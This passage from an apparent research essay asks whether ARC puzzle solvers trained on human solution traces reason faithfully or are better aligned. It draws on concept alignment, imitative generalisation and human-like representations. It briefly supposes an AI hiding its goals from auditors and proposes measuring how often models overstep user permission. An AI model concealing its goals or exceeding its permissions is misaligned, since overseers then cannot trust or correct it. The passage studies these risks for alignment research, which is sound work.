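The probabilities a network assigns to its options may be more informative than its final choice. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) proposes building a graph of human concepts at different levels of generality and measuring how much of a model's uncertainty these concepts account for. In 23b5c85d, a solver assigns a probability to selecting each rectangle. A solver that splits most of its probability between the two smallest rectangles is probably using size, while one that splits it between a tiny and a huge rectangle of the same colour probably isn't. This evidence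 is still indirect, but it requires only the solver's probabilities and uses more of its behaviour than a single right or wrong click.

### How to test a trace-trained solver

Researchers could adapt the tests on written reasoning to find out whether a trace-trained solver's steps explain its answers. They would change the grid, the intention or the reason for a choice partway through a solution, then check whether the final grid changes as the altered step implies.

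#### Change the grid

Suppose the solver has filled the small squares with pink in the hollow-squares puzzle c0f76784, and the medium and large squares are still empty. The researchers swap the positions of the two empty squares and let the solver continue. If it works from the current grid, it will fill the medium square with orange in its new position. If it computed the answer at the start, it will put the orange where the medium square used to be.

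The altered grid should resemble those the solver might receive in normal use. Cloned solvers often fail in unfamiliar situations, so a strange grid could change the answer even if the solver had not been using the grid properly. For the same reason, the researchers should count a changed answer only if it is the one the altered grid implies.

| Final grid | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct for the altered grid | The solver worked from its intermediate grid |
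| Correct for the original grid, or paint in the old positions | The solver had settled the answer earlier |
| Neither | The change confused the solver, and the run is inconclusive |

The score's ceiling is the solver's success rate when it starts from scratch on the rearranged puzzle. If that rate is 80%, and 72% of the interrupted runs end with the right answer for the altered grid, the solver has followed its intermediate grid about 90% as often as it could have.

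A solver that sees only the current grid should pass this test almost automatically, since it has no memory of the old one. The test is more useful for a Decision Transformer, which still has the original grid in its history. Another check that works for any solver is to train a probe on its state before the first move and see whether the probe can predict the finished grid. If it can, the moves probably only write out an answer the network has already computed. That would make the solver more like CogARC's participants, but its moves would be a poor guide to its reasoning.

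#### Change the intention

If the solver predicts an intention label before each move, researchers can test whether it uses the label by replacing "fill the medium square" with "fill the large square". A solver that uses its intentions should fill the large square next. Hu and Clune steered their agent in much the same way by replacing its thoughts. As a control, researchers could insert a label from an unrelated puzzle, which should disrupt the solver without directing it to a particular move. The test requires a network that reads its own label before acting. If the label is only an extra output, it cannot affect the move, so no test is needed.

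#### Change the reason

The hardest part to test is why the solver picked one object and not another. Suppose a probe can read the size of each rectangle in puzzle 23b5c85d from the solver's internal state. Researchers could alter that state so that the probe reads the smallest rectangle as the largest, leave the grid unchanged, and see whether the solver selects a different rectangle. Mondorf and colleagues propose a related experiment, shifting a puzzle's internal representation towards a group of puzzles that share an operation and checking whether the model's behaviour moves in the same direction.

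Equally large changes in random directions would have to serve as a control, because Rodrigues and Kang's probes looked informative until they made that comparison. A failure would also be ambiguous, because the solver might ignore size, or it might store size in several places and use one that the probe missed.

The tests would be most informative if researchers added them to the missing experiment on unseen puzzles and ran them on both the copy trained on human traces and the copy trained on synthetic ones. If both copies followed their altered grids and intentions equally often, any gain in readability would come from working in steps, which a program could supply. Human traces would have a distinct advantage if the copy trained on them were also more likely to choose objects for reasons that people give, such as size, and to change its choice when researchers altered that reason.

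## Would human-like reasoning make an AI aligned?

Suppose a solver trained on human traces picks the rectangle in puzzle 23b5c85d by size, and picks a different one when researchers alter its internal record of the sizes. Passing such a test would be good evidence of cognitive alignment, since the solver would be working on the puzzle much as people do. It would provide little evidence about intent alignment, because the test doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the solver.

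### How trace researchers use the word

Kim and colleagues mostly use "alignment" to mean cognitive alignment. They describe ARCTraj as supervision that "aligns models with human reasoning" and hope for solvers whose reasoning is "aligned with human cognition". Kim, Lee and Kim use "intention alignment" for a property of the data. A trace has it when the logged actions match the intention that the popular grids suggest. Despite the similar name, this differs from intent alignment because the intention belongs to someone solving a puzzle, not someone asking an AI system for something.

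Kim and Kim use "alignment" to mean intent alignment, at least in places, but their position paper contains no experiment on whether better reasoning makes a system respect anyone's objectives.

Work outside the ARC literature suggests three reasons why human-like reasoning might make an AI better aligned. People may be unable to convey what they want to a system that lacks their concepts. A system that draws the conclusions people would draw may be safer when nobody can check it. And systems that represent the world as people do may behave more reliably when conditions change.

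### Shared concepts

An adult and a young child may disagree about how to share juice fairly, even if both want to be fair. Young children tend to believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use this example to argue that AI systems need to share people's concepts before anyone can align their values. They also mention an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background.

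A model can write fluently about its reasoning without meaning what a human reader thinks it means. Rane and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist sees fits both. Similarly, a model might write "smallest rectangle" when it means "rectangle in the rarest colour", and a reader could not tell from puzzles where both descriptions fit the same rectangle.

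In an earlier paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, worked out what goes wrong when a machine tries to learn a person's values from her behaviour. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that best explain what a person did:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

Here ζ is the person's sequence of situations and actions, and R is a candidate set of rewards. To calculate P(ζ | R), the method assumes that the person knows how her surroundings work. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption and infer her picture of the surroundings, T̃, at the same time:

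P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues turned this into three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had pale squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers knew about the notches, and others treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, so it reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The usual method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow. The method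 that also inferred the walker's picture of the maze got the preference right.

A hundred people then judged the same routes. In the hardest case 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the usual one, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. Participants were told that walkers might overlook notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it, so the experiment is weak evidence that people spot such misunderstandings unprompted.

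The paper also gives an upper limit on how far apart the two methods can end up when the learner acts on what it has inferred:

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight on future rewards, and D measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, the worst mismatch between what an action does and what the person thinks it does. Rane and colleagues call the limit tight and take it to show that ignoring misunderstandings is risky. For a door that Alice wrongly believes to be locked, D is 2, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is 180 times R_max. But with that γ, no two ways of acting can differ by more than 20 times R_max, so the limit rules nothing out here. The mazes are better evidence of the risk.

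#### What this means for traces

The learner that succeeded did not share Alice's concepts. It knew the building was open and worked out that she thought it was closed. A clone of Alice would have gone to the restaurant. Rane and colleagues prefer inferring rewards to behaviour cloning for a related reason, which is that a reward carries over to new situations. Someone who avoids spinach at home will probably avoid it in a restaurant too, even though the actions differ.

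Human traces might still be useful for this, but for a different reason than the one Kim and colleagues give. Nearly everyone who attempts an ARC puzzle wants the correct grid, so the goal is known and a wrong answer mostly reflects how the person saw the puzzle. For example, many CogARC participants completed a rotated pattern incorrectly, but not because they preferred the incorrect pattern. A model that learnt to reconstruct people's misreadings from their moves would be doing half of what Rane and colleagues' learner does.

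But the concepts it could learn are ones like "object", "inside" and "symmetrical". Doing what people want also takes concepts such as "private" or "fair", which no grid contains. Rane and colleagues point out that even people with a common language and similar experience can disagree about what "democracy" means. They also argue that people keep adjusting their concepts to each other's through conversation. An ARC trace records someone working alone, so it doesn't capture this.

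### Generalising as people would

Developers can train a model directly only on questions where people can recognise a good answer. They also want it to behave well on questions that people can't answer, and what it does there depends on how it generalises. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, by Beth Barnes, describes a scheme that would let human judgement control how the model generalises. The scheme simplifies an idea by Paul Christiano.

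Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs, D, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A second set, D′, has no labels and includes huskies on grass. The human labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. A network trained on D could learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", since that rule fits D as well as the right one does. Imitative generalisation would proceed as follows:

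1. Let z be a text of instructions for labelling, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. Ask people how plausible various texts are, and train a model to predict their judgements. In practice people would compare two texts, which is easier than giving a probability.
3. Show people a photograph together with a text, ask how likely each label is if the text is right, and train a model to predict this too.
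4. Search for the text z* with the highest total score, log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the photographs x and labels y in D. As the search moves to new texts, keep collecting human judgements on them and retraining both models.
5. Give z* to people, have them label a sample of D′, and train a model on those labels to handle the rest of D′.

Each model then answers only the kind of question it trained on. People generalize from dogs on snow to dogs on grass by reading z* and applying it.

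To illustrate the score with invented numbers, suppose people give the fluffy-dog text a probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel text 1 in a million. If both texts fit the labels equally well, the fluffy-dog text scores higher by ln(10,000), or about 9.2. Now suppose that snow is a slightly better guide, perhaps because some photographs hide most of the dog, and that people assign the correct label an average probability of 95% with the white-pixel text and 90% with the fluffy-dog text. The white-pixel text then gains about 0.054 per photograph and takes the lead after about 170 photographs, unless the search finds a sensible text that fits just as well. Human judgement therefore counts for less as the dataset grows, and the scheme is meant for datasets too large for anyone to read.

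#### Imitating answers or imitating judgement

Barnes wants the scheme because a model trained on questions that people can answer may learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it has learnt enough to give a better one. This is also an argument against simple imitation, since someone relying on such a model to supervise a more capable system would miss whatever people miss. She wants the answers people would give if they had learnt from all the data the model has seen.

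A solver cloned from ARCTraj is closer to the first kind of model, since it learns what people did. Records of which rules people find plausible would suit the scheme better. The written descriptions in H-ARC are a start, though they include only the rule each person chose, not the ones they rejected.

Imitative generalisation also doesn't require a machine to think as people do, because people judge the candidate texts, not the search that produces them. It therefore gives little support to the view that human-like steps make a system safer, but it does support using human data to choose between rules that fit the same examples, which is the basic difficulty in ARC.

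#### What remains unsolved

Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, says it is an understatement that the scheme needs more detail. The main difficulty is z, which has to hold everything a network could learn from the data, be easy to search over, and make sense to a person. Text is readable, but a text containing everything a vision model knows would be enormously long. It is even less clear what instructions would let a person predict how a protein folds.

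Barnes therefore considers making z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could leave low-level vision to the network and check whether its structure fits the notes. If a unit labelled "snow" could activate the husky unit without input from the units for ears or fur, they would mark the annotated network as implausible. This again raises the problem of faithful explanation, because the notes are useful only if they describe what the units compute.

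### Human-like representations and robustness

A system that means well can still do harm if it misjudges unfamiliar situations, so reliability matters for intent alignment too. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether models that represent the world as people do learn better from few examples, which are also what an ARC solver gets. Their theoretical analysis predicted that models with representations very similar or very dissimilar to people's would learn better than those in between, and the performance of 491 computer vision models matched this prediction.

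Models in the middle of the curve may do worst because a consistent disagreement is easier to correct than an inconsistent one. An assistant who always confuses left and right can be corrected with a single instruction, but one who does so half the time can't. If ARC solvers followed the same curve, training on a modest number of traces could make a solver worse before more traces made it better. However, the curve comes from models that classify images, so it may not apply to ARC solvers.

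The models most similar to people also did better on natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and when the kind of image changed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning well from limited data and generalising robustly. The 491 models presumably also differed in size and training, so the comparison alone can't show that similarity caused the robustness.

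Changing a given model's similarity to humans is a better test. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this with pretrained vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Part of their method is a linear transformation that moves a model's representations into a "human-aligned concept space". It preserves each image's nearest neighbours, which should protect distinctions the model already makes well. They compared models before and after alignment on eight classification tasks, using a simple classifier that learnt from one or ten labelled images per class. They report that moving representations into such a space can outperform methods designed specifically for learning from few examples.

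This is the best evidence that making a model more human-like has practical benefits, but it concerns how models represent pictures, not the steps people take to solve problems. The benefits also make a model more competent, not necessarily better aligned, since a robust classifier recognises a pedestrian in fog whether the driver is careful or malicious.

### Goals, values and whose they are

Human-like reasoning alone can't guarantee that an AI has good goals if people can combine that reasoning with almost any goal. Con artists, for example, reason with the same concepts as their victims, and understand them well enough to know which lies will work. Human-like reasoning might still make bad goals easier to notice, since an auditor can follow a fraudster's plan once she finds it. That is a reasonable hope for a system with no motive to hide anything, such as Hu and Clune's maze agent, but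 a system with such a motive might also learn from people how to hide its goals.

In any case, ARC seems unlikely to teach an AI values. Everyone solving a puzzle wants to produce the same grid, and the result doesn't affect anyone else. Mistakes in O2ARC harm no one, and users can undo them. The logs therefore contain no example of a person asking permission, or stopping because the next step would hurt somebody. Supporters could answer that traces need only supply the reasoning, and that developers can teach values by other means. This seems right, but any intent alignment would then come from the other training.

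A clone would copy the mistakes and shortcuts in the traces, but this is a less serious objection. Rane and colleagues suggest a better use for mistakes, as evidence of what someone believed. For example, if people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, an AI system shouldn't conclude that they don't want the money. To apply this to traces, a method would have to separate misreadings from intentions, which Kim, Lee and Kim's labels don't do.

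Steps that no person has taken are a harder problem. Astra already finishes ARC-AGI-3 levels in far fewer actions than the median player, so recordings of typical play can't contain its solutions. Rane and colleagues accept strange solutions when the aim is discovery, citing AlphaGo's win with a move that its opponent said no human would have made. They object to such solutions in settings like driving, where other people have to anticipate what the machine will do. Imitative generalisation is another possible answer, because people would judge the rules a system relies on and would not need to have taken its steps themselves. If the rules are too long to read, Barnes suggests that AI systems could help by debating them in front of a person or by pulling out the relevant parts. This approach depends on finding a form of z that people can understand.

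Finally, a few hundred users of a puzzle website do not represent humanity. A sample of that size may be enough to learn which cells people see as one shape, although these users probably like puzzles more than most people do. It would be a poor basis for learning human values. Rane and colleagues note that people disagree about values "strongly, and often violently", and want a democratic process to keep settling such disputes. Recording ten thousand more puzzle solvers would not help with this, since the puzzles contain no questions about values.

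### A test outside the puzzles

Kim and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to writing programs, controlling robots and automating spreadsheets, but they report solver results only for ARC puzzles. Success in those other areas would show that a skill had transferred, not that the system had changed how it treats the people it works for.

To look for that change directly, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on human traces and another on synthetic traces of the same puzzles, and leave a third without puzzle training. They would then give all three copies ordinary computer tasks without grids. Some requests would depend on a shared concept, such as what counts as a duplicate when a user asks to delete duplicate photographs and the folder contains two different edits of one picture. Other requests would be impossible to complete without going beyond the user's permission,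 as in the OpenAI test that Astra passed. A third group would rest on a mistaken belief, like Alice's about the building.

The copies would need to be about equally good at the work, since a weaker model may overstep less only because it gives up sooner. The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If the copy trained on synthetic traces overstepped in 20% of runs and the copy trained on human traces in 15%, researchers would need about 900 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

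If the copy trained on human traces overstepped less often than the one trained on synthetic traces, that would be the first direct evidence that recordings of puzzle solvers affect intent alignment. If both copies improved equally, human traces would have no distinct advantage here either. The copy trained on human traces might also misread fewer requests but overstep just as often. The traces would then have taught it some human concepts without making it more likely to respect what people want.
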